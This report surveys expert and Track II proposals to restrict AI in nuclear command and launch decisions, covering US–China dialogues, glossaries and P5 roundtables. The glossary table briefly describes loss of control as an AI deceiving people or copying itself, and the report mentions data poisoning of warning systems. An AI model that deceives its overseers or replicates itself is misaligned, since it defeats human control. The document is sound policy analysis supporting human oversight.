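# Expert and Track II recommendations on restricting AI in nuclear launch decisions

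## Nuclear command systems, AI and unofficial diplomacy

Since about 2019, experts outside government have proposed ways to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from deciding on the use of nuclear weapons, or from misleading the people who decide. Some worked in private dialogues between Americans and Chinese, between Americans and Russians, or among specialists from the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Others wrote for bodies such as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) or the European Leadership Network, a London-based group of former ministers, officials and officers. Their proposals range from a one-sentence pledge that only humans may order a launch to long lists of what software may and may not do.

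All these proposals concern nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, procedures and links that warn of attack, support a decision on nuclear use, and carry or block the order. Most of what outsiders know about NC3 concerns the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), some estimates put the American architecture at 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, add that most of these systems also serve conventional forces, which makes it hard to say which systems a rule about "nuclear" AI should cover.

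American planners hold NC3 to a standard they call "always/never". As Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, the forces must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. These demands are in tension because a change that makes launch more certain under attack can also make a mistaken launch easier. Advocates and critics of AI mostly disagree about whether a given tool would do more to ensure that an ordered launch succeeds or to make a mistaken one easier.

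### From detection to launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the rule's first written form to a 1948 National Security Council decision. The Pentagon reaffirmed the rule in 2024. The president does not need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, although officers must refuse an illegal one.

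If Russia fires missiles at the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missiles. Software automatically raises an alert when the readings cross preset thresholds. American practice requires confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, typically infrared and radar, so that one fault cannot cause a false attack to be confirmed. Officers in the command centres then judge whether the alert is real, while other software calculates where and when the warheads will land.

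If the warning stands, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), who explains the options for retaliation. The conference is meant to let several people examine the evidence together, but it looks weak in practice. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes exercises and real missile incidents of the past decade in which the call often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined.

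The president then picks a prepared plan from the "football", a case that a military aide carries nearby, or asks STRATCOM for an alternative if time allows. He proves his identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit", and the Pentagon and STRATCOM send coded messages to the missile crews, submarines and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces quotes the late Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, as saying that land-based missiles fire about two minutes after the order and submarines after about fifteen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* gives two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. Blair also noted that nobody can reverse the order afterwards.

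| | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a submarine near the US coast |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | about 30 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Time to fire US land-based missiles once ordered | about 2 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| Most that remains for detection, assessment, conference, decision and authentication | about 28 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| President's own share | under 10 minutes | less again |

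The third row is simple subtraction. The real margin is smaller because satellites need time to detect the launch and officers need time to assess it. The estimate of under ten minutes comes from analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service.

These figures matter only if the president wants to retaliate before the incoming warheads land, a posture called launch on warning. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, and Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, points out that policy lets a president "ride out" an attack and respond later, after catastrophic losses. Nuclear use might also come at the end of a long crisis. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, contrasts the minutes available under launch on warning with scenarios in which leaders have days or weeks to deliberate. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's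 Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries a good deal about the slower scenarios, because software far from the launch chain could influence what leaders believe long before anyone opens the nuclear briefcase. A rule that covers only the final ten minutes would not address this earlier influence.

Russia's nuclear command system, like the American one, is large and dates from the Cold War. Saltini and colleagues describe China's as simpler and less burdened by old hardware. India and Pakistan give collective bodies authority over launch decisions.

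### False alarms and the Perimeter system

Almost every proposal cites the same three Cold War false alarms. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario of a mass Soviet attack ran on the live computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian warning command, and screens in several command centres showed incoming missiles. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar caused displays to show changing numbers of missiles, and bomber crews started their engines before staff identified the error. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He had no confirmation from radar, and he later said he had doubted that the United States would start a war with five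 missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds.

Advocates of human control cite these cases as proof that a person must stand between a warning and a launch. The cases support that, but less directly than retellings often imply. In 1979 and 1980 people resolved the alarms by checking a second source of data, which a well-designed automatic system could also do. The 1983 case depended much more on one man's judgement of what an enemy would plausibly do, which is harder to program. None of the three alarms reached a head of state, so they provide little evidence of how a president would behave with eight minutes left. The Congressional Research Service records the same disagreement over launch on warning. Critics point to the false alarms, while defenders reply that no president would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that he can always wait.

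The other standard reference is Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in the mid-1980s and Western writers nicknamed the "Dead Hand". Former Soviet officers described it to Western researchers after the Cold War. In a crisis, the leadership would switch it on. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system would test whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If explosions had occurred and the links were dead, launch authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets that would radio launch orders in flight to the surviving missiles. In the better-sourced accounts, the crew takes this final step, although popular accounts often describe Perimeter as fully automatic. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that the system was still on duty.

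The United States once had similar rockets. Cortino and Murphy describe the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which would have broadcast launch codes if leaders could not transmit them in the usual way. That system relayed an order that someone had already given, whereas Perimeter shifted the authority to give one, under conditions its designers had fixed in advance. Perimeter used nothing that engineers today would call machine learning.

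### Kinds of AI and their present use

For nuclear command, the useful distinction is between software whose behaviour people wrote and software whose behaviour came out of data.

Rule-based systems are the older kind of automation. Programmers write the conditions, such as an alert when a heat signature exceeds a certain strength, and the same input always gives the same output. An engineer can trace any result back to a line of instructions. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that security planners have long preferred such systems for nuclear work because their behavior can be predicted and verified.

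With machine learning, engineers instead fit a statistical model to many examples, and the model then sorts new cases by how closely they resemble those examples. Deep learning does this with many-layered neural networks and is good at recognising objects in satellite images or patterns in signals. Its reliability depends on the training examples, and there have been no nuclear missile attacks to learn from. Dumbacher therefore names training data as a notable obstacle to using AI in early warning.

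Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are deep-learning systems trained on very large amounts of text. They generate text on request, such as a summary of intelligence reports or a list of military options. They can also state falsehoods fluently, which is particularly dangerous where tired people under pressure tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

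According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the report of a Washington workshop, the United States uses rule-based AI at several points, including to fuse data for early warning. It is probably exploring machine learning, but it is unclear whether it is considering generative AI, the family that includes language models. Saltini and colleagues write that American systems already automatically make the first characterisation of a threat, report on the readiness of forces, show leaders their options and the consequences, and compose the launch message once a human has decided. Machine learning has come at least close to the warning chain. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, a NORAD program that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture.

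Shanahan, however, writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. He and the Federation can both be right if he means modern learning systems and the Federation counts rule-based ones too. Even so, his claim may conflict with STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress, depending largely on what he means by "directly". STRATCOM promised to use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human "in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves.

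Saltini and colleagues, by contrast, think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. This evidence seems weak, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and study nuclear risks but do not run the warning system or transmit orders. The Federation of American Scientists also reports that much of American NC3 is too old to support modern AI. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that by June 2026 nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from work such as the cyber defence of NC3, while the department concentrated on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The department had used AI for intelligence and planning in its operations in Iran. Such tools are outside NC3, but their output could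 still reach the people who advise a president in a nuclear crisis. Much less is public about the other eight nuclear-armed states.

The effect of a restriction depends on how it defines AI. If the definition includes rule-based software, a broad ban would outlaw warning systems that have run for decades. A definition limited to systems that learn from data would allow a new rule-based system like Perimeter.

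### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort international talks into tracks by who takes part. Track I is for officials, who speak for their governments. Track II is only for people outside government, such as academics, retired officers and former ministers. Track 1.5 mixes outside experts with serving officials, who usually attend in a personal capacity. These distinctions are less clear in practice, because many Chinese and Russian outsiders work at institutes that belong to a ministry or the armed forces, and their American counterparts are often former officials who brief their successors afterwards.

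Governments tolerate these conversations, and sometimes quietly encourage them, because they require little of them and don't bind them to anything. An official can see how the other side reacts to an idea and disown it if the reaction is bad. Contacts also survive when formal talks break down. The Pugwash Conferences, which have brought scientists together across political divides since 1957, kept Soviet and Western specialists talking about test bans and missile defences even when relations between their governments were very bad.

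Unofficial talks are also useful because secrecy limits what officials can discuss. A serving officer cannot explain to a rival how his country's warning system fails, but two retired officers can work through an invented case. The Federation of American Scientists similarly says that researchers can do much of the analysis at home without classified material. Participants in its workshop also suggested Track II talks as a way to educate experts and broaden Chinese thinking about risk, though a Chinese participant might expect the other side to learn from them too.

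This lack of commitment is also the drawback of Track II meetings. Participants may not know what AI their own forces have already installed, and they cannot promise that anyone in government will read their recommendations.

### The authority of different documents

A joint statement by governments carries the most weight, because each side has approved the wording and would suffer some political damage by breaking it, even where the text has no legal force. The best-known commitment in this field was less formal. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published this in a readout, its own account of the meeting, rather than in a joint text. Participants in an unofficial dialogue can also sign a joint statement, but it commits only the people who signed.

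A co-convenors' summary carries less authority because the meeting's organisers write it, and it neither binds the participants nor shows that they agreed. In the Federation of American Scientists' workshop report, the findings describe what "attendees noted", while the recommendations begin with "we recommend" and draw on "subsequent analysis" as well as the discussion. A disclaimer says that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the participants, so the recommendations cannot be cited as the opinion of the thirty specialists who attended.

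Institute reports often express only their authors' views, although the institute's name is on the cover. Cortino and Murphy published through the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, under a notice that they are solely responsible for the report and that the institute does not necessarily endorse their conclusions. Such a report is therefore more like a single author's paper than it looks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, for example, is a policy memo that one fellow wrote during a six-month, part-time programme.

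A recommendation's authority is also a poor guide to the knowledge behind it. Dumbacher speaks only for herself, and the Council on Foreign Relations, which published her paper, takes no positions on policy. But she worked on the details of the Biden–Xi commitment inside the US government, experience that few signatories of longer, more ambitious documents have.

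## Holding an expert dialogue between the United States and China

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), in Beijing, have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, with fourteen rounds held by June 2026. Private dialogues usually leave few public records, but both hosts have published glossaries and essays, and several participants have publicly described how the meetings work. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who took part, so it probably presents the dialogue somewhat too favorably.

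### Origin, funding and participants

In Brookings' public webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, described how the dialogue began. After Tsinghua's World Peace Forum held a session on AI governance in July 2019, Brookings asked CISS's chair, a former vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could start a dialogue, and the teams met that October. Chris Meserole, who helped launch it on the American side, remembered loud talk about an AI arms race and very little contact between Washington and Beijing. He thought that norms against nuclear proliferation had begun between two rival powers and spread to other countries, and he hoped that norms for military AI might do the same.

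The Berggruen Institute and Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams met in neutral countries, and by video during the pandemic. The February 2024 and February 2025 rounds took place in Munich.

Colin Kahl, who led the American team for several years, had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy in the Biden administration. Xiao described a pool of nearly thirty Chinese experts. Not all of them attend every round, but they meet among themselves between rounds. The Chinese working group on terminology included two retired senior colonels and two professors from the People's Liberation Army's National University of Defense Technology. The dialogue is unofficial, but its members know a good deal about how officials and officers in both countries think.

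### Memos, scenarios and games

At first the teams agreed not to publicize the meetings, and they published nothing for several years. Meserole said at the Brookings webinar that this reduced the pressure. He gave as much credit to dinners and side conversations, and thought the participants were lucky to have met in person before the pandemic moved the meetings online.

Meserole particularly valued an exercise before the early rounds in which each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. He reasoned that if Americans believe Chinese engineers don't understand these failures, they will expect China to rush unsafe systems into service and will feel pressure to cut corners themselves. The same holds in reverse. A competent memo from the other side weakens that excuse for cutting corners. But it is only indirect evidence, because a scholar may understand a failure that his country's armed forces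 have done nothing about.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, wrote many of the scenarios. The first were short hypothetical cases, and the earliest set included AI and nuclear use. She described accidents so that nobody could tell which country had caused them. The two sides took turns proposing cases, and their choices showed what each feared most. Later, when the two sides could meet in person, they played games in which mixed teams of Americans and Chinese dealt with an AI mistake during a conventional war.

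Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist who played in the games, recalled that almost everyone kept insisting on a human in the loop. The design made this agreement likely, though it is still encouraging. The players shared a team and the accident belonged to neither country, so nobody had to decide whether the other side was lying about it. Schneider acknowledged that games can also focus on competition, and said that hers had exposed disagreements and misperceptions as well as common ground.

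By the spring of 2024, the teams had agreed that humans must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed a similar principle that November, though the dialogue may not have been the cause. The teams' agreement covers only the final decision, and Shanahan worries about how software influences leaders before then.

### Two glossaries

Early on, the participants found that they were unsure what the other side meant by its main terms. Xiao said that the P5 had encouraged them by publishing a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult talks. A working group on terminology first met by video in August 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the First Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). Six months later, the teams compared their first six terms in Munich.

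Each team collected the definitions in use in its own country, from government documents where possible, and the two teams then discussed the differences instead of negotiating common definitions. China Daily quoted Dong Ting of CISS explaining the purpose at the webinar: "It's about understanding why we define things differently." The work produced separate American and Chinese glossaries, although China Daily called the result a shared glossary and Forrest spoke of a common one. The American glossary, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), states that none of its definitions is official.

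The Chinese team published its first entries in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). In February 2025 the two sides proposed twenty more terms, all about risk, and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Chinese entry on "loss of control" is in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), which the centre put online in January 2026.

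| Term | American meaning | Chinese meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action, even if an operator is able to override it | "Unacceptable" systems are lethal, free of human control for the whole mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people can predict; "acceptable" ones allow people to intervene at any time |
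| Meaningful human control | Operators decide consciously, know enough to judge whether the act is lawful, and have proper training and a weapon designed and tested for control | People confirm at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before the strike |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself | A system stops working by its rules or as people wish, or people lose the ability to manage it |

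China first set out the five features of an unacceptable weapon in a working paper for United Nations talks in 2022. If a weapon must have all five, as the wording suggests, hardly any real system qualifies. A version of the Soviet Perimeter system without its human crew could kill millions and might be impossible to stop, but on a strict reading it would not be "unacceptable", because it would follow fixed rules and learn nothing. The American definition of an autonomous weapon is much wider, but it only describes a category. American policy allows such weapons under certain conditions, which for some of them include a review by senior officials.

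The entries on human control matter more for launch decisions, although neither team wrote them with nuclear weapons in mind. The Chinese experts note that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term in China, and their version concerns the points at which a person must confirm. A president who approved a computer's recommendation after two minutes, with no means of checking it, would have confirmed at a critical point, but he would probably fail the American test of whether he had enough information. Two governments could therefore sign the same sentence about human control and build quite different systems.

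The two sides also define "loss of control" differently. A failure like that of the NORAD chip in 1980 fits the Chinese definition, because the machine stopped working by its rules, but it fits the American one poorly, because officers could still override the displays. The Chinese team notes that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the phrase, which suggests that the team's own definition may well change.

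### The joint essays

In late 2025 members of both teams published a framework by Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, together with replies by an American and two Chinese colleagues. Each signed only their own part, so the disagreements stayed visible. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides an "AI-powered military crisis" into four phases:

- **Initiation.** A system fails, through an error that engineers can identify, an error they cannot, or a natural signal that misleads it. Alternatively, a government uses AI to disrupt or destroy something, on purpose or by accident.
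- **Action.** The other state sees what the system does.
- **Effect.** People, infrastructure, military forces or the environment suffer harm.
- **Response.** The harmed state limits the damage, fights back or retaliates, possibly with AI systems that can fail in turn.

This model suits a stray drone better than a mistaken warning such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Sunlight on clouds caused the satellite system to give a false warning, which is the kind of technical failure Sisson describes. But nobody had been harmed, and the danger lay in how the Soviet Union would respond to an error in its own system.

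Sisson then offers three ways to decide which causes of a crisis governments should deal with first. One is the usual formula for risk:

Risk = probability × seriousness

She concedes that nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probability, which can change how the risks rank. Suppose, using invented figures, that a nuclear war started by an AI error would kill 100 million people. If the chance in a given year is one in ten thousand, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, but if it is one in a million, the toll is 100. Drone accidents that killed 1,000 people a year would rank below nuclear error on the first estimate and above it on the second.

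Governments could instead count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system might start a crisis. This avoids guessing at probabilities, but it misses unforeseen scenarios, and the count depends on how finely analysts divide the cases. Or governments could rank systems by technical maturity and start with those closest to deployment. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, considers this the most practical method, but warns that an immature technology may suddenly come into use. He would start with mature systems while monitoring the others. For nuclear command, ranking by maturity alone could be a poor guide, because a force that adopted AI slowly would rank last however severe the consequences of an error. Sisson would let governments consider severity alongside any of these methods, and sees no basis for trusting one method more than the others.

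In his reply, Kahl is more doubtful that the two sides could verify each other's actions than that they could agree on priorities. Arms control is hard when inspectors cannot tell military equipment from civilian, and he argues that AI makes this worse. The same software may run in civilian and military networks, and a drone or satellite that carries AI looks like one that does not. Inspections thorough enough to tell the difference might expose weaknesses or help spies. He therefore proposes steps that need little inspection. The two countries could compile a common list of failures, exchange documents about testing without sharing code, and protect official channels against faked voices and messages. He would also expand the Biden–Xi commitment to include a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command.

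Sun goes further, wanting the major powers to agree on "red lines", military uses of AI that are strictly off limits, and wanting human control that a state can demonstrate. He writes that in many systems nominally under human control, the person gives formal approval but has little real chance to intervene. This is probably the most useful point in the essays for anyone drafting a restriction, because a state could use such a system and still keep to the letter of a human-control pledge. However, Sun's own rule has a gap, because it would let nuclear command and control keep a human either in the loop or only on the loop, where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An on-the-loop launch system would fire unless somebody intervened in time, which hardly fits the principle Biden and Xi endorsed. Sun may have had other parts of nuclear command in mind.

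Xiao, a colleague at the same centre, also writes of red lines in her reply in the same publication, but she uses the phrase in a different sense. Her red lines mark the areas of national security where the two countries cannot cooperate, and she urges both sides not to keep extending them. She has in mind a security dilemma in which each country's efforts to protect itself alarm the other, and she lists American export controls among its causes.

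### Chinese views on AI in nuclear forces

In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The following month Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays that drew on the Track II rounds. In his essay, Sun calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic" and says that both sides should also consider AI's benefits. He proposes breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps, looking for the risk in each, and then setting red lines that both sides can accept. He also hopes that Britain, France and Russia will adopt the principle of human control, and that experts will discuss extending it to other strategic weapons.

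Sun is more cautious about what the two governments should do soon. Because nuclear forces are so sensitive and verification is so hard, he advises them to build on the principle they already share and not rush into substantive military talks. For now, this leaves the step-by-step analysis to scholars and retired officers. They can do it with hypothetical systems, but someone will eventually have to compare the results with real ones.

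Qi Haotian of Peking University raises a different concern in the same collection. He writes that AI is "embedded" at many points in complicated systems of people and machines, so governments have to manage more than who controls the launch decision. He worries that leaders may rely too much on AI advice based on biased algorithms, bad data or an enemy's manipulation. He is equally concerned that if AI helps the stronger side find and strike the other's nuclear forces, the weaker side may fear losing them and feel pressure to use them first. His proposed remedies for this instability include no-first-use pledges, which China has long advocated.

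This last concern differs from most of what the glossaries and the leaders' statement address. A country could leave every launch decision to humans while using AI to locate its rival's missiles, and the rival would reasonably feel less safe. Chinese specialists will probably raise this concern because their country has the smaller arsenal, and a proposal limited to launch authority would not address it.

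The teams also differ over how soon AI might reach artificial general intelligence, usually defined as matching people at most mental tasks. At the webinar, Lu doubted that current methods would get there, while Xiao said that scientists in China argue fiercely about the question. Schneider thought the date mattered less than the risk that leaders will believe a system is intelligent enough to make large strategic decisions and hand those decisions over to it.

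### The proposals of September 2026

Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, published their recommendations through Brookings as *Advancing human control of military AI* shortly before Xi was due in Washington to meet Trump. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), covers the main points. Sisson argued that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Her rule is looser than the pledge Kahl had suggested, because a person could still order such an attack.

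Jiang would forbid AI to decide independently whether to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and would add protections for energy, finance and health care. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. The glossary teams had deliberately compared meanings without settling on shared definitions. That was a sensible way to begin, but a pledge that both governments sign will eventually need a single text, and the table above suggests that agreeing on one will take substantial negotiation.

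Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, on which one government could tell the other that something was an accident or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing military crisis line. Chinese officials did not take American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023, and she argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. Qi had already suggested a narrower channel on which the two sides would exchange a few facts without arguing about blame. These could include which sector was affected, how confident each side was about the source and whether the signals might be fake. Such short messages might be easier to authorise in advance, but someone would still need permission to send them.

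Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Reuters reported on them.

### Other channels and the limits of the dialogue

Besides the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, Xiao mentions several Track II dialogues on AI and international security. Their subjects range from loss of control to cyberattacks and biological risks, but Xiao does not list nuclear launch among them. In November 2026 Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, announced a project aimed more directly at that subject. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is a research plan to look for measures on AI and nuclear weapons that both Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. It has no agreed recommendations yet.

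Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks are fairly open about the talks' limits. Xiao told the Brookings webinar that political tension had made progress difficult and somewhat limited, and that each new set of sanctions made it harder to meet. When a journalist asked how the two armed forces differed in their use of AI, Schneider replied that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either military. She added that the United States had published its policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. Qi's essay partly answers her point by listing a Chinese position paper on military AI and a global governance initiative. Those texts urge all countries to behave responsibly, but the Pentagon directive he cites alongside them gives orders to US forces.

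Lu cited as a warning the experience of cybersecurity, where governments spent years working on norms for responsible behaviour, then accused each other of breaking them because nobody could verify who had done what. He hoped that AI experts would make more progress by concentrating on technical safety, because neither side wants to lose control of its systems. Kahl's point that AI-enabled platforms are hard to tell from others suggests that verification will be at least as difficult with AI.

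Getting ideas to officials is also difficult. Qi believes Track II work has had "tangible policy impact", but wants the two countries to break through the bureaucratic barriers that keep its findings out of military decisions. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department. In Washington, as AsiaOne notes, responsibility is spread across the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, so American participants have no single office to brief.

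The expert dialogue has at least continued during a gap in official talks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams held six rounds from February 2024 to June 2026, while the two governments went more than two years without official talks on AI after their meeting of May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds that gap remarkable.

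## Holding expert talks that include Russia, France and Britain

The US–China dialogue leaves out Russia, which together with the United States holds about 90 percent of the world's 12,240 nuclear warheads, according to Pugwash (2025). It also leaves out France and Britain, the other two members of the P5. Since 2022, two organisations have brought together experts from all five countries, and their talks have focused increasingly on AI and nuclear command. Older US–Russian and Euro-Atlantic channels also exist, but their members wrote little about AI, and most of the Russians stopped taking part after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

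### The Normandy P5 roundtables

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, ran the five-country meetings as the Normandy P5 Initiative. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, regularly funded it. The initiative is independent of the "P5 Process", the official talks in which the five governments coordinate on treaty matters, but its organisers stayed in touch with diplomats. According to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Consultations with P5 Disarmament Ambassadors* (2022), the organisers consulted envoys of all five countries that summer, including Russia's Andrey Belousov.

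No Russians attended the first roundtable, in Caen on 22 September 2022, because the war in Ukraine had made it impossible to invite them, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on Global Security and Catastrophic Risks* (2022). Russians attended the next one, in Geneva on 16 and 17 March 2023, which the Strategic Foresight Group's *P5 Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) describes as a rare in-person meeting. Governments were more reluctant to include Russia. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reports that Russia was not invited to an international conference on military AI because of the invasion.

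In July 2023 the organisers published ten measures, after 24 experts from the five countries had commented on drafts. The measures included a multilateral agreement to keep a human in the loop wherever NC3 uses AI, and another against "data poisoning", the deliberate corruption of the data that early-warning systems depend on. The organisers wrote in the Strategic Foresight Group's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Measures* (2023) that even experts might not readily accept the list.

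The experts held their first focused session on AI in Geneva between 11 and 13 December 2023. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts’ Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023), they discussed a joint declaration, which the UN Security Council could endorse, that a human will always remain in the loop. They also wanted the official P5 Process to put AI on its agenda and the next review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to hold a special session on it. They suggested that each country work out its own red lines by rehearsing how it would respond in particular scenarios.

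The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), a summary of an online meeting on 24 June 2024, records a general belief that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear systems would be hard to reach, since the P5 had failed to agree even on a broad declaration about human responsibility. Governments avoided the subject because of secrecy and competition, because they thought the technology immature, or because they denied that it posed any risk. The summary also includes the view that a joint declaration "ought to be achievable", since the five had already made such statements individually or as a trio of the United States, Britain and France. It does not identify speakers, so it is unclear whether two camps disagreed or the same people were pessimistic about real limits and hopeful about a short declaration.

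The participants also seem to have differed over how to negotiate. Many stressed that AI could not be separated from cyber and space security, but the summary also links the chance of a declaration to handling the issue separately. A government that wants a quick pledge would probably need to accept that separation, while one with wider grievances has a reason to refuse it.

### Two accounts of the December 2024 meeting

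The last roundtable took place in Geneva on 5 and 6 December 2024. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) reports that participants expressed "several conflicting views" but does not list them. The convenors describe the text, like the earlier Geneva summaries, as their own best effort and "not a consensus document".

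The summary starts from the rule that humans must always decide on nuclear use. The experts wanted more work on what keeps human judgement meaningful, and better training for the people who use AI. They also suggested national fail-safe reviews, a quick way to communicate when an AI system malfunctions, and adding AI terms to the P5's nuclear glossary. They proposed joint guidelines against systems that might automatically launch a pre-emptive strike because an algorithm predicted an attack.

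The Strategic Foresight Group wrote its own account, *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024). In February 2025, it and its funder, the Future of Life Institute, published a policy briefing, *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*. The Geneva Centre hosted roundtables that fed into the briefing but did not co-write it. The three texts differ on matters that anyone drafting a restriction would have to settle.

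| | Geneva summary | Strategic Foresight Group's account | Policy briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning systems | Keep neural networks out of all military systems, above all nuclear ones | Permit "probabilistic" AI for threat detection and decision support if another source is available for comparison | The same, with launch command physically cut off from warning and decision-support systems |
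| Transparency | Critical; the P5 should discuss how they are bringing AI into nuclear systems | Ideal but hard to carry out, because the necessary verification looks impractical for now | A distant goal; begin by requiring that operators can understand a system's decisions |
| New international agency | Not proposed | Not proposed | Proposed, perhaps starting with joint training only |

The Geneva wording on neural networks is probably too strict for any of the five governments to adopt, because it would rule out image recognition throughout their armed forces. The convenors' reasoning is also a little loose, because they call neural networks "non-deterministic" when a trained network with fixed settings will usually give the same output for the same input. A better objection is that engineers have no data from real nuclear attacks to train a network on.

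Allowing these systems alongside a second source only helps if the two sources fail independently. If two warning systems each report a false attack once in 1,000 checks and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same check about once in a million. But if they share flawed data, they could be wrong together almost once in 1,000 checks. The briefing partly addresses this by recommending research into duplicate algorithms trained on different datasets.

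Separating the launch command from the warning software would prevent a false alarm from automatically becoming an order, but a president could still believe the alarm. The briefing recognises this problem, noting that the staff who brief a leader would use AI to gather their material even if everyone agreed to keep it out of the command itself. It therefore calls for a P5 declaration that covers human responsibility for decision support and communications as well as for the final decision, which goes well beyond what Biden and Xi agreed.

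The briefing also argues that leaders may gain time to think if software analyses a warning faster than people can. But if both sides use the software to act faster, the advantage disappears and each may have to leave more decisions to machines. Whether a tool gives leaders more time therefore depends partly on how the adversary uses a similar one, so no national review can settle the question alone.

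### US–Russian and Euro-Atlantic channels

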